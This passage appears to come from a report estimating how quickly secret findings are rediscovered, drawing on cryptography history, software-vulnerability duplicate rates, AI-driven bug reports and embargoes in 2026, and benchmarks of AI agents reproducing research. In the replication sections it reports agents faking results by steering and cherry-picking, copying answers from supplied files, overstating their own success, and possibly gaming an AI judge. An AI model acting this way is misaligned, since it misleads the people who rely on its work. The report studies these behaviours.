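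Averaging the lags would be a mistake, because a case normally enters such a table only if someone repeated the discovery and the first discoverer's papers later became public. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when keeping it has no further benefit. Often the benefit has ended because outsiders already have the result. A finding that nobody has rediscovered is more likely to stay secret, and so to be missing from the table.

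Studying only rediscovered secrets can badly understate how long secrets last. Suppose that every secret has a 5% chance of rediscovery each year, and that historians see only the secrets that outsiders find within 25 years. Outsiders would find 72% of them, with a median lag of 8.7 years, although the true median wait would be 13.5 years. If the yearly chance were 1%, they would find only 22%, with a median lag of 11.7 years, although the true median wait would be 69 years. A historian who saw only the rediscovered secrets could hardly tell the two cases apart, because they differ mainly in how many secrets nobody found within 25 years.

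These cases are more useful for checking a forecast than for producing one. GCHQ's experience is a reason to doubt confident forecasts that a result like Cocks's will stay unique for ten years. Because of IBM's experience, we should also doubt that a powerful method must reach the open literature within five years, even when outsiders can study a cipher built to resist it.

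## How quickly do others find the same software flaw?

Historians can date only a handful of rediscoveries of secret science, but software companies have recorded thousands of flaws that two people found separately. A flaw is a specific mistake in a program, so it is fairly easy to tell whether two reports describe the same one. The finder usually tells the program's maintainers privately, and they keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready. Programmers call this agreed period of secrecy an embargo. If someone else reports the same flaw during the embargo, the maintainers have the dates of both reports.

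These records still miss many rediscoveries. Few people report a flaw after the fix comes out, and criminals and spies who find one keep it to themselves.

### Counting duplicate reports

In 2005 Andy Ozment counted 14 flaws for which Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder. They made up 7.69% of the total, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023). Ozment was responding to Eric Rescorla's argument that finding and fixing flaws did little good in the long run. That argument holds only if rediscovery is very rare, because otherwise attackers will eventually find the flaws nobody fixes. Ozment's count cast doubt on rediscovery being that rare, but 14 cases are few, and some of the people who shared credit may have worked together.

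*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a Harvard study, used a much larger sample of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. Of these, 340 (12.7%) had been reported by at least two parties. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android.

The rediscovery rate was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use, but the sample had 57 flaws and the records were poor. In 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, after it had gone unreported for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta.

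Most second reports came quickly. Other people reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws again within a month, 9.5% within three months and 10.2% within a year. For Android, the figures were 13.9%, 20.2% and 21.9%.

In structural biology, the more promising results had more rivals, but software may show the opposite pattern. Bugcrowd, a company that connects businesses with people who look for flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had a second finder, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity grades. This is probably because programmers protect critical code more carefully, which makes its remaining flaws harder to find. A lack of interest can't explain the difference, since everyone would like to find a severe flaw.

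### Aitel's criticism

Herr, Schneier and Morris had published a first version in July 2017 that put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20%. The security researcher Dave Aitel examined their data and argued on his blog, CyberSecPolitics, that the data did not support the paper. The Chrome duplicates seemed to come from fuzzers, which are programs that feed junk data to other software until it crashes. In most cases he could check, the same fuzzer had found the same flaw repeatedly. Almost all the Android duplicates he examined were in code that handles media files, and he attributed these to fuzzers too. Others only looked like duplicates because one official reference number covered several flaws. Aitel thought professionals would believe a rate of 5% a year but would suspect a data error if they saw 20%.

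Herr and colleagues accepted part of this criticism in their October revision. They had originally relied on labels in Chrome's database, and many of the "duplicates" were automatic reports from Google's own fuzzing system or repeat reports by one person. They checked the cases by hand and kept only those with two different reporters, which lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

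The count included flaws found by both Google's fuzzer and an outsider, because attackers can run fuzzers too. This is the right choice for a forecast, because the two finders discovered the flaw independently.

Herr and colleagues reported no problems in the Android data, so that part of the dispute remains open. Excluding Android would change the overall figure little, leaving 263 duplicates among 2,327 flaws, or 11.3%.

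### Flaws in a private stockpile

Governments and companies sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can use them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined one such collection of more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016. Each had working attack code, and over half were still unknown to the public. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. The flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery, though about a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of a flaw predicted how long it would last.

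The 5.7% annual rediscovery rate and the 6.9-year average life do not fit a single constant rate. At 5.7% a year, the average life would be about 17 years, and an average of 6.9 years would require a rate of about 13.5%. The likely reason is that a stockpile contains many old flaws that have lasted because they are harder to find, while the average life is measured from discovery. If so, the holder of a new flaw should expect a rate closer to 13.5%, which gives a median of 4.8 years before someone else finds it, instead of 12.

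Both figures include only discoveries that became public. If a foreign intelligence agency found one of these flaws and kept it secret, that discovery would be missing from the data, so the true rediscovery rate is probably higher. The sample is also small, with usable dates for only 127 flaws.

Herr and colleagues rejected RAND's estimate as too low, especially its finding that outsiders disclosed less than 1% of the flaws within 90 days. But they acknowledged that the two studies measured different things. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled group already held and had chosen for their usefulness, while their Harvard study measured how often any two parties reported the same flaw to the people who could fix it.

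### Why a share of duplicates is not a yearly rate

As with races to solve protein structures, the share of flaws that someone else also finds depends on how long others had to find them. For software, that is the time it took to fix the flaw.

Atefi and colleagues give the share and the average time to a fix for two browsers, using reports up to 2022. Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome. If a share *s* of flaws has a second finder within *D* days, and the rate is constant, the yearly rate is

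1 − (1 − *s*)^(365/*D*).

| Where the flaw was | Share found again | Average days to a fix | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, public releases | 8.6% | 81 | 34% |
| Chromium, development versions | 4.3% | 12 | 72% |
| Firefox, public releases | 9.3% | 74 | 38% |
| Firefox, development versions | 12.4% | 103 | 37% |

In Chromium, people were half as likely to rediscover a flaw in a development version as in a public release, but they had less than a sixth of the time to do so. The yearly rate of rediscovery was about twice as high in development versions, even though only 198 outsiders had reported flaws in them, compared with 1,297 for public releases. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in public releases are harder to find. In Firefox, the difference between the two kinds of release disappears once we account for how long flaws took to fix.

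These yearly rates are probably too high, because they assume that second reports would keep arriving at the same pace if nobody fixed the flaw. In the Harvard data, most second reports arrived in the first month. Fixes explain some of the later decline, but probably more of it occurs because the easiest flaws are rediscovered early, leaving the harder ones. For a Chromium flaw that stayed secret and unfixed for a year, the chance of a second finder was probably between 9% and 34%.

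### Duplicate reports in 2026

Duplicate reports became much more common once people could search for flaws with language models. Willy Tarreau, who handles reports on the private security list for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), described the change in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes. About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week, with the increase consisting of worthless AI output. From the beginning of 2026, the list received five to ten reports a day, and most were correct. Duplicates arrived daily, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

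In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) also said that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to add a fix. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. The invalid reports were each wrong in a different way, so a repeat report is some evidence that a flaw is real.

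Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed the duplication on "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (GamingOnLinux, 2026). *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the same explanation for duplicates in curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

The number of duplicate reports would have risen steeply even if two AI tools were no more likely than two people to find the same flaw, because the number of pairs of reports that could match grows roughly with the square of the number of reports. Suppose the kernel has 5,000 flaws that are all equally easy to find. Ten reports in a month make 45 pairs, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching, so a duplicate would arrive about once every nine years. With 225 reports a month, there are 25,200 pairs, and about five would match each month.

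Five matches a month is far fewer than one a day. To produce 30 matches a month, the reports would have to come from only about 840 equally findable flaws. The number of reports alone could therefore explain much of the change in this example, but the finders must also be concentrating on the same flaws.

*AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a kernel flaw that Hyunwoo Kim reported in May 2026 and Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported nine hours later. The faulty code dated from January 2017, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, so it had existed for about nine years before the first report.

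A related flaw had become public about a week earlier, which probably led several people to look in the same place. AI may have helped them search, but the publicity alone could explain the coincidence. Two discoveries of Heartbleed coincided in a similar way, long before these AI tools existed. A forecast that assumes a constant yearly rate of rediscovery cannot predict such clusters.

The embargo on this flaw and a related one was due to last until 12 May but ended on 7 May, when a third person published the details. He told iTnews that he had noticed the problem in a public code change and had not used AI. His finding was not a rediscovery, because he learned of the flaw from the fix.

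### How long is the wait now?

Bagnall did not say how long the second reports on Samba took. Assume that they arrived within 30 days, so that a third of flaws have a second finder in that time. With a constant rate, the median wait is

30 × ln 0.5 / ln(2/3) ≈ 51 days.

At RAND's 5.7% a year it is

ln 0.5 / ln 0.943 ≈ 11.8 years,

or more than 80 times as long. The result is only as good as the assumption. If the same third took 90 days to appear, the median would be about 154 days.

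The two groups of flaws differ too much for this comparison to show that AI has made rediscovery 80 times faster. Skilled people found RAND's flaws and kept those useful to an attacker. The Samba reports can come from anyone who runs a tool on the freely downloadable code, and they include minor flaws. Stenberg notes that new findings in general tend to be less serious. Samba's maintainers can also count every report sent to them, whereas RAND could detect a second finder only if the flaw became public.

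A fair test would use the same flaws in both periods. The owner of an old stockpile could run current models on the affected programs and count how many of the stockpiled flaws they found. Nobody has published such a test, and *SoK*, a November 2026 survey of language models in this field, still cites RAND's 5.7% rediscovery rate for privately held flaws. That figure predates these tools, so it is a poor guide to how long a stockpile will last now.

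The difference between the estimates matters most for long embargoes. The table gives the chance of a second finder before an embargo ends, assuming a constant rate in each column:

| Length of embargo | RAND's stockpile | Chromium public releases | A third found again in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 0.8% | 9% |
| 14 days | 0.2% | 1.5% | 17% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 3% | 33% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 10% | 70% |

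Before 2026, 90 days was a common limit on how long a flaw was kept private before disclosure. On the older figures, someone else was fairly unlikely to find the same flaw within that time, but if the Samba assumption is right, this is now more likely than not.

### Are flaws found by AI already public?

Some maintainers have concluded that embargoes on flaws found with AI are pointless. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security fixes for several large open-source projects, started a mailing-list discussion by saying he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw somebody had found with a language model. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that people should consider such flaws "already publicly known". In May, Torvalds similarly called flaws detected by AI "pretty much by definition not secret". Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, observed that the developers of several programs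 for looking up internet addresses seemed to agree. Their slides, *Brace for Upgrades* (Špaček, Lexis and colleagues, 2026), warn of independent rediscovery and list embargoes as "not upheld".

These maintainers also have practical reasons to work in public. People can't see what others have already sent to a private list, so they keep reporting the same flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the kernel's new rules. Stanley found that handling so many reports privately led to accidental leaks, and that publishing them would let more people help. Tarreau (2026) argued that an embargo leaves users exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He thinks an attacker doesn't need the best model for this, because someone determined can run a small one several times.

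But just because others could find a flaw doesn't mean everybody knows about it. Most flaws don't have a second finder within a month, even if a third do. Some attackers will have found flaws without reporting them, so the true overlap is higher, but probably not close to 100%.

Tests of different models on the same code also show limited overlap. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo gave three models the same three open-source projects. They found 121 potential issues, of which 100 came from only one model, 20 from two, and one from all three. The headline understates how often another model matched a given model's discovery. Counting each model's discoveries separately gives 143, and another model matched 43 of them, or 30%, which is close to Bagnall's third. More runs of each model would probably have produced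 more matches.

Models often examine code that contains a flaw without reporting it. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search parts of Windows for unknown flaws. For 77 of 110 new findings, another model had examined the same function by the same stage of its run but never reported a flaw there.

Stanley's colleagues gave him other arguments for keeping embargoes. They said new data took about six months to enter a public model, longer than his projects' 90-day limit. This was their answer to the worry that a model could learn an embargoed flaw from one user and reveal it to another. They also argued that language models were slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could find a flaw with one was like saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. This argument is weaker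 now that searching is cheap. Echo's least expensive search cost about $22 and found valid flaws that a model costing $303 had missed.

The best argument for secrecy is that it keeps a flaw from people who would not have found it themselves. Bagnall points out that language models also make it easier to build an attack from a published fix or announcement. This makes it more important that everyone can install the fix at the same time, at least where unskilled attackers are the main worry. According to *SoK*, a fix for software on office computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines in a large organisation. If maintainers publish a flaw before they have fixed it, every attacker can learn about it while users have nothing to install.

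Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that confidentiality matters much less than it did, because attackers can ask their own models. But he adds that attackers probably have the same main difficulty as defenders, which is working out which results are real. This weakens the case for treating every AI finding as public, because a confirmed report saves an attacker that checking. For BIND, one of the address-lookup programs, Špaček and colleagues judged fewer than 10% of reports to be valid.

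Partial secrecy has become harder to maintain, though. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a flaw concerned, but whose AI agents found it before the public fix was available. An embargoed flaw can thus become like a redacted finding as soon as someone hints at it. Tarreau responds by releasing fixes quickly and leaving unnecessary details out of the accompanying notes. But models may recognise a security fix even without those notes. When jefftk gave three models only the code change from the May case, one rated it as certainly a security fix, another as probably one, and the third as probably not one.

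Some organisations want to keep coordinating disclosure. In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a five-stage process in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Writing for Red Hat, a Linux distributor, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on human trust. jefftk favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time.

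On these numbers, a short embargo seems better than none. A maintainer who can release a fix in a week faces about a 9% chance of a second finder on the Samba assumption, while publishing immediately would expose users to any attacker for that week. If a fix takes three months, somebody else will probably find the flaw before it is released, especially if the original finder used a popular model with a simple request. In that case it may be better to warn users early and tell them how to reduce the risk while they wait.

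## Can AI agents reproduce published results?

Researchers test replication by giving an AI agent a published paper and asking it to obtain the same result, a task much like filling in a redacted finding. The easiest version is to rerun the original code. Rebuilding the work from the paper alone is much harder, and so is checking whether the claim holds on new data. By late 2026, the best agents could nearly always rerun tidy code but rarely rebuilt a whole result, and hardly anyone had tested whether they could check claims on new data.

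### Rerunning the authors' code

Reproducing a paper can be difficult even with its code and data, because software libraries change and instructions leave things out. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) looked at 28 machine learning papers from a 2022 reproducibility challenge, all with code and data. Volunteers had fully reproduced only 18.

Siegel and colleagues built a test from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, and kept half of them for the final evaluation. At the hardest level, the agent received the code, the data and the authors' introductory notes. It had to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a model was. The researchers ran each paper's code three times, and the agent's numbers had to fall within the range predicted from those runs. The agent failed a paper if it got any answer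 wrong. The study has no separate human score, but people had already reproduced every paper.

The best agent passed 21% of the papers in September 2024. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that by December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 78%, and 95% after the researchers corrected the grading. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then repaired the test more thoroughly. The best agent passed all 39 tasks in the new version, and several others missed only one. Two agents also passed all 19 tasks in a second set, drawn mostly from engineering and physics.

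Much of the improvement came from better scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Opus 4.5 had passed only 42% in the researchers' own scaffold before the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Anthropic's Claude Code. The chance that an agent rediscovers something can therefore jump between model releases as well as when a new model comes out. The test's public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the cost of the 78% run as about $87, or less than $2 a paper.

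Agents also help people reproduce results. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised experiment on 20 machine learning and social science papers, and people working with an agent finished in less than half the time of those without one. The true difference is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished.

Papers that nobody has checked in advance are harder for agents to reproduce. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) had agents try to reproduce one central number from each of 100 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. Code, data and trained models had been released for 34 of the papers, and the best of four agents reproduced 14 of these (41%). The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and stronger agents would probably do better. Some failures may also be due to problems in the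 papers, since no person reproduced them on the same computers.

### Rebuilding the work from the paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 machine learning papers from a 2024 conference without the authors' code. The agent received each paper and some clarifications from its authors. It could search the web but had to write all the code itself, including a script that ran all the experiments. The researchers then ran that script on a fresh machine.

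For each paper, the researchers and one of its authors broke the work down into small requirements, 8,316 across the 20 papers. Some concern whether the code is correct, others whether it ran or whether the results match. An AI judge marks each requirement as passed or failed. If *w*ᵢ is the weight of requirement *i*, and *s*ᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the score is

Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1.

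An agent can therefore score well by writing good code without ever obtaining the paper's result.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in the main experiment, 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, which rose to 24.4% when the researchers stopped it from finishing early and changed its instructions, and to 26.0% when they also gave it 36 hours. For comparison, they recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts at each averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. The model led early on but made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day.

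Those models are now very old, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review from September, still gives these figures for how agents compare with people. Newer tests cover other sciences. *PRBench* (2026) used 30 physics papers. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) used 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, and gave agents the simulation software that specialists use. It tested ten combinations of model and scaffold, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and counted a paper as fully reproduced if the agent scored above 90%.

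| Study | Date | Papers | Best average score | Most papers fully reproduced by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues | April 2025 | 20 in machine learning | 26% | Not reported |
| *PRBench* | March 2026 | 30 in physics | 34% | None |
| Salunkhe and colleagues, papers without code | September 2026 | 33 in machine learning | Not comparable | 5 (15%) |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | October 2026 | 93 in six sciences | 59% | 13 (14%) |

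The last two columns can differ widely. In *PAPERBENCHX*, the best average score was 59%, yet no agent fully reproduced more than 14% of the papers. Agents often built a reasonable model and ran it, but then failed to produce valid evidence for the paper's claim. The average score therefore doesn't measure the chance that an agent reaches a result. A high partial score could still matter to the holder of a restricted finding if a skilled person could complete the remaining work.

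The best of the ten combinations fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers. Counting every paper that at least one combination fully reproduced raises the total to 22. No combination fully reproduced any of the other 71, though each had only one attempt per paper.

People seem to do better than agents at reproducing machine learning papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite Edward Raff, who reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. The comparison is rough because Raff's papers were older and his effort lasted much longer than any agent's run.

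Many of the agents' failures look fixable. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of the available computing time on average, and the most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Someone determined to get a result could tell the agent to keep going and check its work, as Starace and colleagues did with o1. This doesn't always help, since the same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%.

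### Filling in missing figures

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) describes a test in which agents had to recreate missing figures from papers. The researchers took 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science and blacked out one results figure at a time, which gave 310 tasks. The agent received the rest of the paper, internet access, a share of one graphics processor and an hour to work. If the original experiment was too big for these limits, the agent had to run a faithful smaller version.

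Falck and colleagues used 242 of the tasks to train an agent called Faraday, a fairly small model that delegates programming to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Faraday outscored both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the training tasks. The fairer comparison is on 68 tasks from scientific papers it had not trained on. Faraday outscored both models on 60% of these, and its average score was 6% better than Claude's and 8% better than GPT-5.5's.

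The difference was often whether the agent ran the real experiment. One paper showed that a neural network could learn to produce precisely timed signals. When training failed, Faraday's programming assistant tried to set up the network by hand to produce the right signal. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the expected behaviour and then picked the version that showed it, so its result looked right but was poor evidence that the network could learn to produce the signals.

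AI systems also did the grading. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a scoring guide for each task without seeing the missing figure. GPT-5.5 then compared the agent's figure with the original, examined its code and the record of its work, and gave marks on criteria such as experimental method and honesty. Faraday's training had rewarded it for high marks from the same kind of judge, so some of its lead may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

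In the first of two checks of the judge against human experts, Falck and colleagues chose ten tasks on which two AI judges disagreed and asked experts to rank the attempts. They scored agreement from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (identical rankings). The judge's agreement with the experts was only 0.19, but the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.30. Two runs of the same AI judge agreed at 0.66, so it was more consistent than the experts but not clearly more accurate. Choosing disputed tasks probably lowered the figures involving experts.

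The second check used tasks on which the AI judge had put Faraday well ahead. Experts ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, compared with about 14 expected by chance. This is good evidence that Faraday's largest wins are real, but not that experts would prefer its work on a typical task.

All the agents did worse on newer papers. Falck and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training data contain less about recent papers and because recent experiments are harder to scale down. If the first explanation is right, agents' scores on famous old papers overstate how well they would reproduce a result that nobody has discussed in public.

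This test also removes a figure showing the result but leaves the agent the method and the text explaining the claim. A censor would remove the method instead.

### Testing a claim on new data

A claim can reproduce perfectly on the original data and still be false more generally. In much of social science and medicine, checking whether it holds more generally means recruiting new participants, which an agent cannot do by running code. This check is easier in machine learning because an agent can download another dataset.

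Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write two variations on each of ten tasks. One tested the same claim on a different dataset or in a different environment, and the other tested a different claim in the original setting. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 variations. The researchers had not checked the AI judge on such tasks, and there were no published results to compare the answers with. The scores suggest which agent did better work, but not how often either reached the right conclusion.

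An agent that checks claims must also be able to recognise bad ones. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes REPRO-Bench, a test of this skill. The agent receives a social science paper, its code and original data, and a list of its main findings, then rates from 1 to 4 how well the findings reproduce. The test deliberately includes papers with weak results.

A much larger exercise suggests that such verdicts are still unreliable. In July and August 2026, the AI company Hugging Face invited people to use their coding agents to try to reproduce papers from that year's ICML, a machine learning conference. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) explains that an automated judge checked the logs that participants published. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. The judge marked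 at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and counted 266 papers (12%) as fully reproduced.

Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11%. A conflict was possible only when at least two teams worked on the same paper, so the rate among those papers was at least 11%. Some teams ran only small versions of the experiments, which may explain part of the disagreement. If agents looking for a restricted finding make similar mistakes, some will reach the right idea, wrongly conclude that it doesn't work and give up.

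### Grading errors and cheating

Errors in a test can stay hidden until agents become good at it. When the best score on CORE-Bench was about 20%, nobody noticed that the grading rejected some correct answers over tiny rounding differences. Carlini's run exposed wrong grades on eight tasks, and another task was impossible because its dataset was no longer online. Nadgir and colleagues eventually found errors in 15 tasks, which make agents look less capable than they are. They also found 20 tasks that inflate agents' scores by allowing shortcuts, for example because the answer was already in a file.

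Some of the apparent failures in newer tests may also be grading errors. *PAPERBENCHX* reduced this risk by having experts complete every task before giving it to agents. It also deleted all of an agent's results and reran the agent's code without internet access, so the agent could not earn marks by copying a number from the paper into its output. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, also judged the questions that needed scientific interpretation.

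Outright cheating seems uncommon where researchers have looked for it. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using forbidden sources such as the authors' code. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, agents copied a number that came with the released files in 9 of 400 runs. Someone who wants a restricted finding would have no reason to follow rules against these shortcuts.

Agents also judge their own success poorly. Salunkhe and colleagues' agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the AI judge confirmed only 73. The model MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. People who graded the same runs without seeing the judge's scores mostly agreed with it. Nadgir and colleagues found agents that succeeded 93% of the time but reported 32% confidence. Anyone using such an agent to look for a dangerous result would need another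 way to check whether it had worked, which is easy for a broken cipher but can be very hard for a simulation.

### Which papers researchers can test

Researchers test agents on papers whose results a computer can check. Siegel and colleagues started with 5,090 packages of code and kept 90, each of which had to run in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* criticises the resulting bias towards work that is already known to reproduce. For a restricted finding, that bias matters less than the preference for short, tidy experiments, because the holder normally believes the finding is real and wants to know how soon someone else could reach it.

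Larger experiments were much harder for the agents in Salunkhe and colleagues' study. They succeeded in one of 48 attempts at papers in the highest computing band, but used only 6.2% of the computing time available. The researchers suspect that these papers are also more complicated.

*ReplicationBench* (2025) uses astrophysics papers because the field relies on archived data and computation and needs few new physical experiments. It divides the papers into tasks that cover the experimental setup, derivations, data analysis and code. None of these tests includes laboratory work, which would be needed to reproduce many restricted findings in microbiology.

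### What replication can tell the holder of a restricted finding

These tests are most useful for redacted findings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 41% of papers when the authors had released everything, 27% when it had to train the papers' models, and 12% when it also had to write the code. Holding back code and trained models seems to have cut its success rate by about two-thirds, although each figure comes from a different set of papers.

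Publishing a dangerous result without its code might delay its reproduction by only a year or two, if agents improve at rebuilding work from a paper as quickly as they did at rerunning code. Their scores on the code-rerunning test rose from 21% to 95% in 15 months, partly because of corrected grading. One test's history is weak evidence, though, and reconstructing a method may be harder for agents than installing software.

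A censor would usually remove a few crucial steps from a paper, but hardly any reproduction test does this. The closest may be AutoExperiment, which Salunkhe and colleagues describe as deleting up to five functions from the working code of four papers. Someone who holds a restricted finding could run a better test by redacting harmless papers from the same field in the same way and measuring how often current agents restore the missing steps. The papers should be newer than the models' training data, so that the agents cannot reproduce those steps from memory.

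Replication is much less informative about a withheld finding that nobody suspects, because even a perfect score would not show that an agent could come up with the question. Tests that hide the result are only somewhat better evidence of that ability.

A low score is more useful, because agents that cannot reproduce a kind of experiment with the paper in front of them are unlikely to make a similar discovery by the same route without it. This applies only to that kind of work. In 2026, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, AI produced research-level proofs in number theory and fluid dynamics, while agents still failed to reproduce most of the simulations in *PAPERBENCHX*. A holder should therefore look at replication scores for the methods the restricted finding requires, not an average across science.

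## Can AI agents reach a result they have not been shown?

An agent that can reproduce a published result might never have reached it alone. Researchers study this by testing for blind rediscovery, in which an agent reaches a known result that is in neither its training data nor the materials it is given. They choose a real finding, hide it from the agent, provide a starting point, and score how much of the finding the agent recovers. Agents have recovered anything from almost nothing to about three-quarters of a hidden finding. The scores depend on the model, how its operators organise the work, and how much the starting point reveals.

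### How a starting point gives away the answer

An agent can tell from a research question that the topic is worth studying and probably has an answer. It can tell from a dataset where to look, and from a target to beat that somebody thinks improvement is possible.

An invented example shows how much a question can be worth. Suppose an agent could investigate any of 1,000 questions in a field. Only one leads to the hidden finding, and an agent that asks it has a 30% chance of getting there. If the tester supplies the question, two independent attempts are enough for a better-than-even chance:

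1 − 0.7^2 = 0.51.

If the agent picks a question at random each time, its chance per attempt is 0.03%, and it needs about 2,400 attempts to do as well. Real agents don't choose at random, so the difference is smaller when the question is obvious. But this difference is why tests that supply the question are better evidence about redacted findings than about withheld ones.

An agent tested on whether it can reach a restricted finding should have the published papers that led up to it, because anyone searching for the finding can read them. A question worded by someone who already knows the answer can spoil the test, because it may give the agent a hint that a real searcher would not have.

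### Rediscovering published findings

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 papers on the behaviour of language models from leading machine learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Agents received the research question behind one main result of each paper, along with the datasets and evaluation criteria, but not the experimental design or the conclusion. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. The withheld conclusion was that accuracy is highest when the information is near the start or end, and lowest in the middle.

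A language model then split the agent's conclusion and the published result into single claims and compared them. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper. Recall, *R*, is the share of the paper's claims that the agent recovered. The score combines them:

F₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If a paper made eight claims and an agent makes four, two of them right, the agent's precision is 50%, its recall is 25% and its score is 33 out of 100.

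Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, had the highest average score, 46.7. The other three agents scored between 31.9 and 41.9. Most of the runs date from August 2025, so current models would probably do better. Three of the agents also tried ten tasks from computer vision and the analysis of neural networks, and each averaged below 25.

The agents failed more often at planning experiments and drawing conclusions than at writing code. One hidden paper had measured racial bias in medical predictions. The human researchers removed every sign of race from patients' notes, added back a single label, and compared the predictions. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race. Claude Code scored zero on this task in all three runs.

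Results also varied widely between runs of the same agent. On one task Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would give. Someone looking for a restricted finding can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If one run in three succeeds, three independent runs have about a 70% chance of at least one success, though the person would still have to work out which run was correct.

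*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* used newer models and a more elaborate system called Station. Six agents work in parallel, choose their own lines of research, and publish papers for one another in an internal archive. A supervising agent makes the others stick to a chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. Every 50 rounds, each agent must review its work as an outside expert would. The agents were initially three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of Claude Opus 4.8 and one of GPT-5.5, and the team worked for 300 rounds without internet access.

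The researchers hid the results of three conference papers and divided each into 10 to 12 smaller findings. They supplied the research question and the experimental set-up, such as a trained model to examine. GPT-5.5 judged which findings the agents' final reports had recovered, and a blinded expert mostly agreed with it. For comparison, two other research systems had the same questions and the same total time for experiments:

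| Question supplied (shortened) | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do programs that learn a game by trial and error form internal plans, and how do these guide their behaviour? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do language models' outputs have a low-rank structure that can support prediction or generation? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
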